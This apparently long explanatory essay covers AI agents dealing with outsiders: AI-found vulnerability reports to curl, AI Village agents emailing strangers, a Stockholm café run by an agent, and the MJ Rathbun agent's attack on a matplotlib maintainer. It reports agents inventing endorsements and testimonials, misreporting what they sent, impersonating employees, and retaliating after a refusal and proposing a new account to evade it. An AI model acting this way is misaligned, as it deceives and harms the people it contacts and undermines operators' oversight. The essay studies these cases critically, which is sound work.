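Other projects' experience suggests that a bounty was neither necessary nor sufficient for a flood of reports. In the discussion after Stenberg's February talk, an audience member said their project had never paid for reports but had still seen them rise by 600%. According to HackerOne's figures for the previous year, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, received about as many reports as before, or slightly fewer.

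Better tools are the more likely explanation for the rise in good reports. When Stenberg asked around in April, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, but it seems unlikely that so many projects had all recently changed how they paid for reports. curl had also begun receiving accurate AI-assisted reports while its bounty was still running. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of over two hundred possible problems, found mostly with a tool called ZeroPath, and curl merged about 50 fixes from it. His reports were among the best curl had received, though other people using AI tools sent some of its worst that same autumn.

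Either cause, or both, could have ended the slop. One way to find out would be to compare projects that kept paying for reports through spring 2026 with projects that had never paid. If slop disappeared from both at about the same time, ending the bounty probably wasn't the reason. HackerOne could also check whether the accounts that sent slop in 2025 stopped reporting or began to send accurate reports, though people who changed accounts would make the result less clear. The most direct test would be for curl to bring back the bounty for a few months, but the maintainers probably wouldn't agree to that.

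If the models have improved, someone who uses an agent to look for flaws is now less likely to send nonsense by accident. If the slop stopped only because curl stopped paying for reports, projects that still pay should expect more of it.

### What Mythos found in curl

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public immediately. Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never received it. Eventually someone who already had access scanned curl for him, and he received the results on 6 May.

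The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and judged one to be a real vulnerability, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

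This was one scan of one project, and other AI tools had already checked the code. Stenberg counted between 200 and 300 bug fixes that those tools had prompted over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easy-to-find bugs were gone. The next release still fixed 18 vulnerabilities, at the time the most in any curl update, and one of them had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

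In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that Stenberg ranks among curl's worst in a long time. She had found it with the company's new OSS Scanner, which he presumes uses its AI models. The flaw was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The Mythos scan had listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the scan missed it, and the small number of findings was weaker evidence of curl's safety than it seemed.

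### How a project handles a real flaw

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed date. The September flaw was disclosed this way.

1. The reporter sends the details through the private channel that the project has chosen. Tong did so on 15 September 2026, and included a packaged environment in which the team could reproduce the attack.
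2. The team checks the flaw and rates it. curl has four levels, and within hours it had confirmed this one, which it rated HIGH, the second most serious.
3. The team and the reporter agree on a patch, work out which versions are affected and write a notice for users.
4. They settle on a release date. curl shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six, a compromise between leaving users exposed and making mistakes in a hurry.
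5. The project warns the people who pass its software on to others. Stenberg (2026) planned to alert a mailing list for makers of operating systems, and curl's paying customers, ahead of the release.
6. The project publishes the fix and the details together, in this case on 14 October.

Some projects never answer security reports, so reporters often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the vulnerability whether or not a fix exists. The deadline gives the project a reason to act, and publication lets users protect themselves if it doesn't.

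Suppose an agent had found the same flaw and posted it as a public issue on 15 September. Anyone could have read how to attack curl's users 29 days before a fix was available. curl's administrators could have deleted the issue within minutes, but GitHub emails new issues to people who follow a project, and deleting the page doesn't remove those emails or any copies other programs have made. Even the issue's title could be enough to help an attacker find the flaw. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a vulnerability, an "army of AI-using researchers" searches for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fix. An attacker who knew that something was wrong with uploads over HTTP/2 could point a model at that code in the same way.

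Since 26 October 2026, curl has required reporters to file LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities as public issues, and keeps only HIGH and CRITICAL ones private, so an agent can't follow a blanket rule against posting flaws in public. Over 90% of submissions in the last few years fell below HIGH. Stenberg hopes the change will let more people share the work, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the less severe flaws.

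An agent reporting to curl therefore has to rate the flaw before it knows where to send it, and Stenberg finds that AI models, like people, are still bad at judging severity. He isn't very worried that somebody will post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. An agent whose operator has told it not to exaggerate may be more likely to do so. Anyone in doubt can still report privately and ask the team for a rating, which is the safer default for an agent.

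The right channel for reports has also changed repeatedly. Within ten months, curl moved private reports from HackerOne to GitHub and back, closed submissions for July, and then sent most reports to its public tracker. An agent working from its training data, or from instructions its operator saved in the spring, could easily use the wrong channel. It needs to read the project's current policy just before sending each report.

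### How AI companies check their findings

Google and Anthropic have people check their models' findings before contacting a project. Google has said that its bug-hunting agent, Big Sleep, finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, and that a human expert reviews the report before it is sent. Google announced the first 20 of these flaws in August 2025. Anthropic has described a similar process for Mythos, in which the model tries to confirm its own findings and professional reviewers then check them by hand.

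Big Sleep also sent curl a report that month. As far as Stenberg could tell, it was the first in which AI had accurately identified a vulnerability. He couldn't know how much of the work a person had done, but the exchange felt very human to him. A year later, the team needed only hours to confirm Tong's report.

The Mythos scan of curl in May didn't go through the same process, because it was a service to the project. Its notes describe a model rereading the source code to verify each finding. Curl's own team did the human check and accepted one in five findings. An outside review of curl in June, which Stenberg believed used OpenAI's models, had a similar yield. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on it and listed 22 issues of varying severity, one of which the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

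A finding can be reproducible without being a vulnerability. The three false alarms from Mythos concerned things that curl really does, so a reviewer could have confirmed all three by running the code. To reject them, the reviewer would have had to learn from curl's documentation that the behaviour was a known limitation. Stenberg advises reporters to understand what the software is meant to do before they call something a flaw. He also asks for a first paragraph written by a person, a program that triggers the problem and, if possible, a patch, which saves the team time even if it is only 80% right.

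### When correct reports are still a burden

FFmpeg is a free library that much video software uses to read and convert files. In 2025, Google's AI tool Big Sleep reported a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from 1990s LucasArts games. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, but complained publicly that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in hobbyists' code and leaving volunteers to repair them. They wanted Google to send patches or money along with its reports. Google had also begun to announce, within a week of reporting a flaw, which project it was in. The developers objected to working against Google's 90-day disclosure deadline.

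Security researchers replied that the format's age offers little protection, because an attacker chooses which file to send and FFmpeg may try to open it. The flaw also existed whether or not Google reported it, and someone else with a similar tool might have exploited it without telling anyone. Stenberg makes much the same argument to people who tell him to ignore anything AI has found, writing that ignoring a real vulnerability leaves users vulnerable.

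This is a good reason to report the flaw, but it doesn't settle who should do the rest of the work. Google could have attached a patch without keeping anything from FFmpeg's users. Not every correct report is worth acting on, either. Stenberg complains that AI models now find odd combinations of curl's options that misbehave but nobody is likely to use. Whenever he issues a CVE for one, security teams around the world have to update their copies of curl. He has considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, but under the CVE programme's appeals process somebody else could then issue the CVEs.

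More money would help, since Stenberg says curl would use it to pay more developers. But the companies that rely on curl have been slow to offer it. During the July pause, only customers with a paid support contract could get help with a vulnerability. Stenberg had thought this might persuade some worried companies to sign up, but none did.

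## Unsolicited email: the AI Village experiment

curl invites strangers to report flaws, so its maintainers have agreed to hear from them, even if they regret some of the results. At Christmas 2025, AI agents emailed well-known programmers who had given no such invitation, to thank them for their work. The emails were polite and named the AI model that had written them. At least two recipients complained to the agents, and a third was furious.

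### A computer, an inbox and a goal

The agents belonged to the AI Village, an experiment that the American nonprofit Sage began in April 2025. Sage gave four agents computers, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money as they could for charity. They collected $257 for Helen Keller International in a week, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*. Sage has changed the goal regularly since, and by December 2025 it was running ten agents on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

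Each agent has a Google Workspace account and sends email by clicking through Gmail in a browser. After the opening message, the agents work almost entirely on their own, so when given a goal such as raising money, they decide whom to contact and how often. Sage publishes a record of what the agents do.

### About 300 emails in two weeks

*What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky's November 2025 post on Sage's website, describes how four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Some of the emails were meant to help reduce global poverty, one of the agents' goals. In these, the agents promoted a tool to NGOs that Claude Opus 4.1 had built for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Another goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, so the agents copied Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle, and sent their version to games journalists and podcast hosts.

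Heifer International, the only NGO to answer, turned the agents down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and later emails added to the claim. In one, an agent told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but another agent had run that test. Other emails said that Heifer had adopted the tool or was deploying it worldwide. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of validation, and its emails repeated the claim.

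The emails about the game included invented testimonials and user numbers. Tekofsky found no passage in which a model stated an intention to deceive, but a journalist who believed the numbers would still have been misled.

Most of the Claude models' emails contained errors or inventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with seven truthful emails, but the sample is small. In the emails about the game, the Claude models typically drifted from the facts after five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped before it would have done the same.

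The figure of 300 is rough. The post originally stated that the agents "sent" about 300 emails, and Sage later changed this to "attempted to send". The agents had made up most of the addresses, and the revised post estimates that only a few dozen emails reached a person. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 60, then 8% to 20% got through. Tekofsky doesn't explain how Sage counted the emails or checked which ones arrived, or give the exact share of errors. The agents' own reports would be a poor basis for a count. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reported that it had sent emails to promote its online store, but a fan pointed out that it hadn't.

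### How an agent found Rob Pike's address

On 22 December, Village co-creator Adam Binksmith gave the agents a new goal for the week: "do random acts of kindness". He asked them to do as many as possible, for a variety of people, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents mostly applied an easier condition than Binksmith's. They counted an act once Gmail reported the message as sent and the Sent folder had grown by one. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a page on Sage's website, reports 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed positive reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, and Sage warns that it may contain mistakes. If the figures are roughly right, almost none of the acts met Binksmith's condition.

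One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the Village's logs. Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built around, stores an author's name and email address with every commit. GitHub shows a commit as raw text, including the email address, to anyone who adds ".patch" to the end of its URL. Claude Opus 4.5 did this with a commit in Go's repository, and at 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day it logged that it had found Pike's address. Over the next six minutes it typed a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, then clicked Send.

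In the previous half hour it had also thanked Anders Hejlsberg, who designed C#, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. Its candidates for the next email included Linus Torvalds and Brendan Eich. According to AI Digest, Claude Haiku 4.5 had emailed both men the day before.

Nobody at Sage reviewed the message to Pike. In the log, the agent repeatedly checked the email, but only to confirm that it was ready to send and had been sent. Binksmith had chosen the goal, and the agent chose the recipient, found the address and wrote the text.

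The email disclosed that it came from an AI system. It also warned that the Village publishes conversations with its agents by default, so anyone who replied to complain risked having the complaint published online. The email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people who blamed Anthropic, although it had no part in running the experiment.

Pike posted the email on Bluesky with a furious reply. He accused the AI industry of damaging the planet and society, and was appalled that its machines were thanking him for striving for simpler software. He didn't mention the time he spent reading the message.

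### Should a person approve each message?

Willison objected to Sage letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He argued that only humans should decide to take up a stranger's time. Sage's November post had presented the invented claims as the interesting part, but Willison thought this missed the point, because AI models will obviously make mistakes.

Binksmith replied that Sage wants to find out how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, which require them to interact with the real world. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but conceded that people had reacted more negatively than Sage would have predicted, and that Sage should probably have acted sooner, when the agents started writing to charities.

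He is probably right about the time each recipient lost. Even if all 157 acts were emails and each took 30 seconds to read, reading them all took less than 80 minutes. But agents with this goal seem to pick famous people whose addresses are easy to find, so different operators' agents are likely to pick the same ones. If a thousand operators set the goal and each of their agents thanked Pike once, he would need more than eight hours to read the emails, while each operator would see only one harmless email to him in its log.

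An approval step would have left most of the experiment intact. Sage could have let the agents write whatever they liked and click Send, then held each message until a person had read it. Sage would still have learned whom the agents chose to contact and what they wrote. At a minute each, reading 157 emails would have taken about two hours and forty minutes over four days.

If Sage had held the emails back, it would have learned less about how people react. Sage didn't expect the anger, and might not have discovered it by testing the emails on volunteers, who would have been expecting them. This is the best argument for Binksmith's side, but it means that the recipients supplied the most useful data without agreeing to take part.

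Requiring approval might not have stopped the email to Pike either. A reviewer at Sage would have seen a courteous message that was honest about its sender and praised Pike for work he had actually done. Since Sage underestimated how badly people would take such emails, the reviewer could easily have let it through. The reviewer would have had a better chance of stopping the emails about Heifer, because the charity's two refusals were in the agents' inboxes.

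Approval also means less as the number of messages grows. Someone who clicks "approve" on 40 drafts in a row is reviewing them, but has hardly decided to contact 40 people. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually, which suggests that reviewers may not sustain even this much attention. To meet Willison's objection, a person would have to choose the recipients, or at least ask why each one would want to hear from an agent.

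### What Sage changed

On 26 December, Sage updated the agents' prompt to prohibit unsolicited emails. Under the rule, as AI Digest describes it, an agent may not email anyone who hasn't contacted it first.

Willison at first thought that Sage should have disabled the agents' email accounts. He then realised that this wouldn't be enough, because an agent with a web browser could sign up for a free account elsewhere. An operator could also block email sites, but would have to keep blocking more sites, since an agent can reach people through almost any site that accepts text.

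When the agents could no longer send thank-you emails, they readily switched to preparing contributions to open-source projects. Thirty-seven minutes after the first rule, Binksmith added another that prohibited pull requests and comments on GitHub. Without it, the maintainers the agents had been thanking would also have had code to review.

It is less clear whether the complaints themselves affected the agents. Dan Abramov, a programmer, had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to tell the whole Village that spamming people isn't kindness, and van Rossum had replied "Stop." In its summary, AI Digest dates the complaints to Christmas Day and says the agents changed course in response. But it also quotes an agent saying that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which suggests that the agent discussed them only after the rule was in place. The record is therefore stronger evidence that the agents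 obeyed their operator than that they would have stopped when a recipient asked.

The agents spent the rest of that day writing a guide to "consent-centric kindness" and building a web form where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form, and when they got no answer, they left notes for the next day.

The agents later returned to fundraising in public. In a post for the Village's first anniversary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced itself as an AI agent and asked for donations to Doctors Without Borders. The post appeared on a version of the Effective Altruism Forum that is apparently meant for bots. Forum readers could skip the post, and nobody received it by email.

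### A café that wrote to the police

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money and businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge, though people make the coffee. The company told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself, according to The New Indian Express' *The barista is human*. Mona could hardly do this without contacting outsiders, and it arranged contracts, permits and deliveries.

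*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of some of the results. The agent applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit through an online service that didn't require BankID, a Swedish electronic ID. It included a sketch of the street outside, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When it made mistakes in orders, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the agent also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

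Willison considered this much worse than the email to Pike, because suppliers had to correct the agent's mistakes and the police had to deal with its drawing. He proposed that such experiments keep their own human operators in the loop "for outbound actions that affect other people".

The suppliers have some protection that the police don't, because a wholesaler can charge for a late change or drop a customer who causes too much trouble. Some might welcome the extra fees. A permit office has to process every application it receives, so a bad one from the café delays the ones behind it. People submit poor sketches too, but they have usually looked at the street first.

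Andon Labs' founders reject the premise of Willison's rule. According to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026), they believe that keeping humans in the loop won't work at scale, and that the question is how to align AI systems that will run things alone. They could be right about large companies, but the café is so small that someone at Andon Labs could have read its letters to the authorities before they went out. In November 2026 it was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

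### Consent to be contacted

In an online discussion under a comment by benatkin, one person asked why anybody would make a fuss about a thank-you email at Christmas. Another answered that nobody had decided to thank Pike, so it wasn't a thank-you email. This seems a fair description of what went wrong. When a reader thanks an author, the author learns that somebody found the work useful and took the trouble to say so. Pike could learn little more from the agent's email than that he was famous and that his address was easy to find, and better wording wouldn't have changed that.

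The goal was harmless too, but it was Sage's goal, and Pike had no say in it. Binksmith did try to take account of the recipients by requiring their confirmation. But an agent could get that confirmation only after sending the email, when people who didn't want it had already received it. Asking for permission first would also have meant sending an unsolicited email.

Having someone's address doesn't make it acceptable to email them either. The address in a commit identifies who made the change, and the ".patch" trick reveals it even when the author has hidden it on their profile. Maintainers are especially easy to find this way, and an agent using the name Kai Gritun has also emailed some of them. Charities usually publish an address because they expect enquiries, so writing to Heifer about a benefits tool was fairly ordinary. The agents' main fault in that campaign was what they went on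 to claim. The claims in Pike's case were accurate, but contacting him was the problem.

Forbidding agents from ever writing first was a sensible way for Sage to stop the emails quickly, but it would go too far as a general rule. It would prevent an agent from reporting a real vulnerability to a security address that a project had published for that purpose. Some uninvited messages from people are also welcome, but a person normally chooses the recipient for a reason and spends time writing, which limits how many messages they send. An agent told to do as many acts of kindness as possible has no such limit, so it makes sense to let it write unprompted only to recipients who have asked for that kind of message, and to leave other cases to its operator.

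## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer after a refusal

The AI Village's agents stopped emailing strangers when their operator told them to. In February 2026, a different agent was refused by a third party. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed its pull request, which would have saved a few millionths of a second at a time in a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent responded by looking through his past work and publishing a post that accused him of prejudice.

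### From pull request to apology

The agent went by MJ Rathbun, apparently after a zoologist who studied crustaceans. It ran on OpenClaw and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. On its website, it called itself a "scientific coding specialist" whose mission was to improve research software. Shambaugh (2026) quotes the website in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case.

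The timeline below draws on GitHub activity data that Shambaugh published, the agent's own version of events, and later reports. The date the agent's account was opened comes from Longterm Wiki, a secondary source.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Someone opens the account crabby-rathbun |
| Tuesday 10 February, evening | The account begins 59 hours of continuous activity |
| Night of 10–11 February | The agent opens pull request 31132 and Shambaugh closes it. The agent publishes its attack eight hours into the 59, and about two hours after the pull request by its own account |
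| By Thursday 12 February | The agent apologises, and Shambaugh publishes his first post |
| Friday 13 February, morning | The 59 hours end, though the agent stays active afterwards |
| About 17 February | The operator makes an anonymous statement, and the account goes quiet soon afterwards |

The attack was a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post by the agent, lists the steps it took. The agent looked up Shambaugh's account with GitHub's command-line tool, searched his contributions to matplotlib and found at least seven merged performance improvements. It then built its case on the project having merged his 25% speed-up but closed the agent's 36% one. After publishing the attack, the agent posted a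 link to it on the closed pull request. Shambaugh says the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

The second post ends with a list of next steps. One is to consider appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers, which would have been the normal thing to do first.

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that the post was a wholly inappropriate response, and that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. The agent apologised there and in another blog post, but it left the attack online and kept sending pull requests to other projects. An apology from such an agent is weak evidence about what it will do next time. Between sessions it remembers only what its files contain, so the apology will affect its later behaviour only if the agent or a person records the lesson in those files.

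About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. These generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's post and readers hadn't seen Shambaugh's account or the full discussion on GitHub.

### Whether the speed gain held up

To draw a line, matplotlib combines a list of horizontal positions and a list of vertical positions into pairs. The function `np.column_stack` does this by alternating between the two lists as it writes to memory. The proposed replacement, `np.vstack().T`, copies each list in one block and then presents the result as pairs without moving the data again. The agent wrote a script to check where the swap was safe and made the swap in three places.

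The agent reported that the time per call fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds and called this 36% faster. A user of the forum Lemmy, nimble, pointed out that a 36% reduction in time makes the operation 57% faster, so the agent had understated the improvement. The user also noticed that the pull request changed four files, not the three given in its description, and that the agent had copied its figures from the original issue.

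Shambaugh had written that issue. He had found the improvement, described the solution and run the benchmarks himself. Both numbers the agent compared, "my 36%" and "his 25%", therefore came from Shambaugh's work.

The change saves 7.45 microseconds per call, so a program would have to make about 134,000 calls to save one second. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth pursuing. Shambaugh says they wouldn't have merged the code anyway. The idea was his, so its failure is little evidence against the agent's programming, but the agent could have measured the speed-up on a few different machines first.

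### Should a project judge only the code?

matplotlib had two grounds for closing the pull request. Its contribution rule requires a human in the loop for any new code, and that person must be able to show that they understand the change. The issue also carried the label "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) noted, which marks small tasks for newcomers. Shambaugh's closing comment relied mainly on the second ground. It said that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was intended for human contributors.

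The agent argued that a project should judge code on its merits and ignore who wrote it. This is a decent argument, because users benefit just as much from a faster chart if an agent wrote the code, and a rule about who can contribute will sometimes keep out good work. The agent was also right that nobody had reviewed its code before Shambaugh closed the request.

But some of what a maintainer needs to know isn't in the code. If a merged change slows down somebody's machine a year later, the maintainers will want to ask its contributor why they made it and whether it's safe to undo. The agent could probably have explained its three edits the night it made them, but it couldn't promise to be available later, and its account went quiet less than a month after it was opened. matplotlib's rule doesn't exclude AI-written code. The operator could have read the edits, made sure they understood them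 and submitted them personally, though for a different issue.

Judging every submission on its merits also takes reviewers' time, which the rule is meant to save. Here the maintainers reached their verdict on the speed gain only after further discussion.

The second ground is harder to argue with because it doesn't depend on the quality of the code. Shambaugh spent longer writing up the issue than making the change himself would have taken, so that a new programmer could learn how the project works by making a small but real contribution. Merging even a perfect pull request from an agent would have closed the issue without teaching anyone.

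A reader called John objected that this doesn't fit with the maintainers' later decision, since they would have rejected a newcomer's work too. He said Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the agent's version on performance grounds. Another reader, Iori, replied that a person learns something from the feedback. John has a point that the issue turned out to be a poor one to give a beginner. But Shambaugh apparently didn't know that when he closed the request, and he would have had to review it to find out.

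### How the operator ran the agent

The operator's statement, much of which Shambaugh reprints, described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. It rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. Scheduled jobs started it at intervals to check for mentions on GitHub, look for projects, open pull requests and respond to issues. The operator had told the agent to create and manage most of these jobs itself.

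The isolation protected the operator from the agent but did not protect the people the agent contacted. The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, because they preferred reading the blog to receiving messages. A post about the closed pull request was therefore roughly what they had asked for, whatever they thought of its contents. Because the blog was public, anyone could read about a problem there as soon as the operator could.

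The operator says they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent told them about a comment on a pull request, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was therefore already bringing some of its conversations to a person before replying. This could have served as an approval step, but the operator told the agent to skip it. When the agent later reported the angry reaction to its attack, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional".

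OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and call things out. One entry included "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you," and another told it to champion free speech. The operator couldn't say when either entry had appeared or changed. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit it, and this agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it may have picked up ideas. The file also told the agent to tell its user about any edit, but an operator who wanted fewer messages could easily have missed the notice.

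Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no instructions to be malicious and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Its "only real rule" is not to be an asshole. That rule may have failed because an agent that has already interpreted a refusal as discrimination can treat an attack as standing up to a bully.

The file may not fully explain the agent's behavior, though. Its instructions also make brevity mandatory, with one sentence wherever one will do, but the agent wrote 1,100 words.

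### Did a person direct the post?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent or prompted it by hand in a chat session. In the version he finds most likely, the operator supplied some provocative lines for the personality file and the agent added others. The agent then wrote and published the attack by itself, and the operator was too curious about the result to stop it.

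The activity data are good evidence against the 5% case. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It produced researched posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have written them. The posts also differ in style from the operator's statement, which rambles, has spelling mistakes and uses curly apostrophes. The agent's posts read like typical AI text and use straight apostrophes.

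This evidence does little to distinguish the 75% case from the 20% case. If the operator had sent one line telling the agent to retaliate, the account would have shown the same regular activity and the same fast, AI-sounding prose. It is very unlikely that one person steered the agent for all 59 hours, but somebody could have steered it for part of that time.

The relevant evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from the two parties under suspicion. The operator denies having directed the attack or read it in advance, but has an obvious reason to say so. One of the denials reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. The agent wrote that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but seemed to say in the same comment that it had deployed itself. Its behaviour is a little more informative. It apologised and attacked nobody else, whereas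 someone using it to cause trouble would probably have exploited the sudden attention more. On the other side, the operator kept quiet for six days. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists.

Sceptics think people accepted too quickly that the agent acted on its own. In a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg wrote that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged" agent and points out that much of the striking behaviour on Moltbook had clearly come from people. Sysdig's forum post *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* questions whether the statement came from the operator. A reader of Shambaugh's blog, ag, thought it far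 more likely that the operator wanted to punish Shambaugh. The operator needn't have asked for an attack explicitly, ag added, because a request for an emotional response to discrimination would have been enough.

Shambaugh's odds still seem reasonable. The agent had a blog, a standing instruction to write about its dealings on GitHub, the line "Don't stand down" in its SOUL.md file and an operator who didn't want to be consulted, so it didn't need an order to write a post like this. But this is a judgment about plausibility, and the logs add little to it. A transcript of that night's session, including any messages from the operator, would nearly settle the question, and the edit history of SOUL.md would show where "Don't stand down" came from. The operator is most likely to have both, but could alter them before publishing. The AI companies' records would be harder to fake, but each company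 would have only some of them.

Shambaugh thinks that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people assume, because either way targeted harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. ag thinks it matters a great deal. Shambaugh is probably right as far as the next victim is concerned, but ag is probably right for someone deciding whether to run an agent. If the operator ordered the attack, people who would never give such an order can learn little from it about their own agents. If the operator didn't, then someone who means no harm can cause it just by letting an agent post to a blog unsupervised.

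### What a refusal tests

Agents do well on coding tasks partly by not giving up. If a test fails, they try another fix, and if a file is missing, they search for it. In its account of its two hours, MJ Rathbun recorded the closure of its pull request under "Obstacle encountered". Further down, it listed a command it couldn't find and a wrongly formatted web address under "Obstacles". The agent seems to have responded to all of these by looking for another route to its goal. But Shambaugh's refusal was a decision he was entitled to make, and the agent should have recognised this and stopped.

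After the refusal, it would have been acceptable for the agent to ask what kind of contribution the project would welcome, keep the change in its own fork, tell its operator or make one polite appeal to the other maintainers. Instead, its blog post put pressure on the maintainer who had refused the change. Longterm Wiki reports that the agent also suggested closing the pull request and reopening it from a different account, which would have evaded the decision.

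Code quality is a poor predictor of which of these an agent will choose. Better code also makes the problem harder to notice, because projects refuse the agent less often. To be 95% confident that an agent retaliates after fewer than one refusal in 100, an operator would need to see about 300 refusals without an incident, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. If projects merge 90% of the agent's pull requests, it would have to send about 3,000 to collect that many refusals.

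Staging the refusals would take much less effort. An operator could set up a private project, give the agent what looks like a working blog and email account, let it submit a correct change, and reject the change for a reason unrelated to the code. The operator could repeat this with curt, polite and unfair refusals. The test would be most useful if the agent had the same personality file and standing instructions as in real use, because a model that behaves well under its default settings might not do so when told it is a "scientific programming God".

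Retaliation seems to be rare. Agents open millions of pull requests, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like his. There has been at least one milder case, however. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. It protested that its edits cited verifiable sources, an argument from merit much like MJ Rathbun's. Complaining about a ban is fairly common online, but MJ Rathbun went further by researching a named volunteer and publicly criticising his character.

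### Nobody to hold responsible

Shambaugh had said that whoever deployed the agent was responsible for it, but for six days neither he nor the public knew who that was. Anyone could run OpenClaw on their own computer without registering, and Moltbook required only an unverified X account. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported during that time that the agent was still running and that nobody had claimed it. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by posting an agreed code from one of the agent's accounts.

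Shambaugh also wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down. That is slightly overstated in this case, because GitHub hosted both the account and the blog and could have removed them. But the operator could then have opened another account under another name, and Shambaugh still would not have known whom to hold responsible. He asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record.

The way Ars Technica, a technology news site, handled a mistake in its coverage of the story shows how accountability normally works. Its article attributed quotes to Shambaugh that a reporter's AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, and the reporter apologised publicly. Readers left more than 1,300 comments, and they knew whom to blame. Ars Technica had good reason to put things right because its reputation had taken years to build, whereas the name MJ Rathbun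 was less than two weeks old and its owner could abandon it without losing anything.

The agent argued that its operator wasn't fully responsible. A boss can dismiss a subordinate, it wrote, but an operator can do little more than add a note to the agent's prompt. This is wrong, because an operator can switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked for that after the statement appeared, and the account soon stopped. The agent also claimed that a boss who objects only after the event is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand, when in fact the boss who urged restraint is less responsible.

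The operator's anonymous statement only partly helped. The agent was no longer running and Shambaugh could now question the operator, but nobody could check the answers or make the operator repair the damage. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's identity and location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. matplotlib's rule would have helped here too, because it requires a person to vouch for each change, which gives the maintainers someone to complain to.

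## Agents acting under a contributor's name: Fedora and "Kai Gritun"

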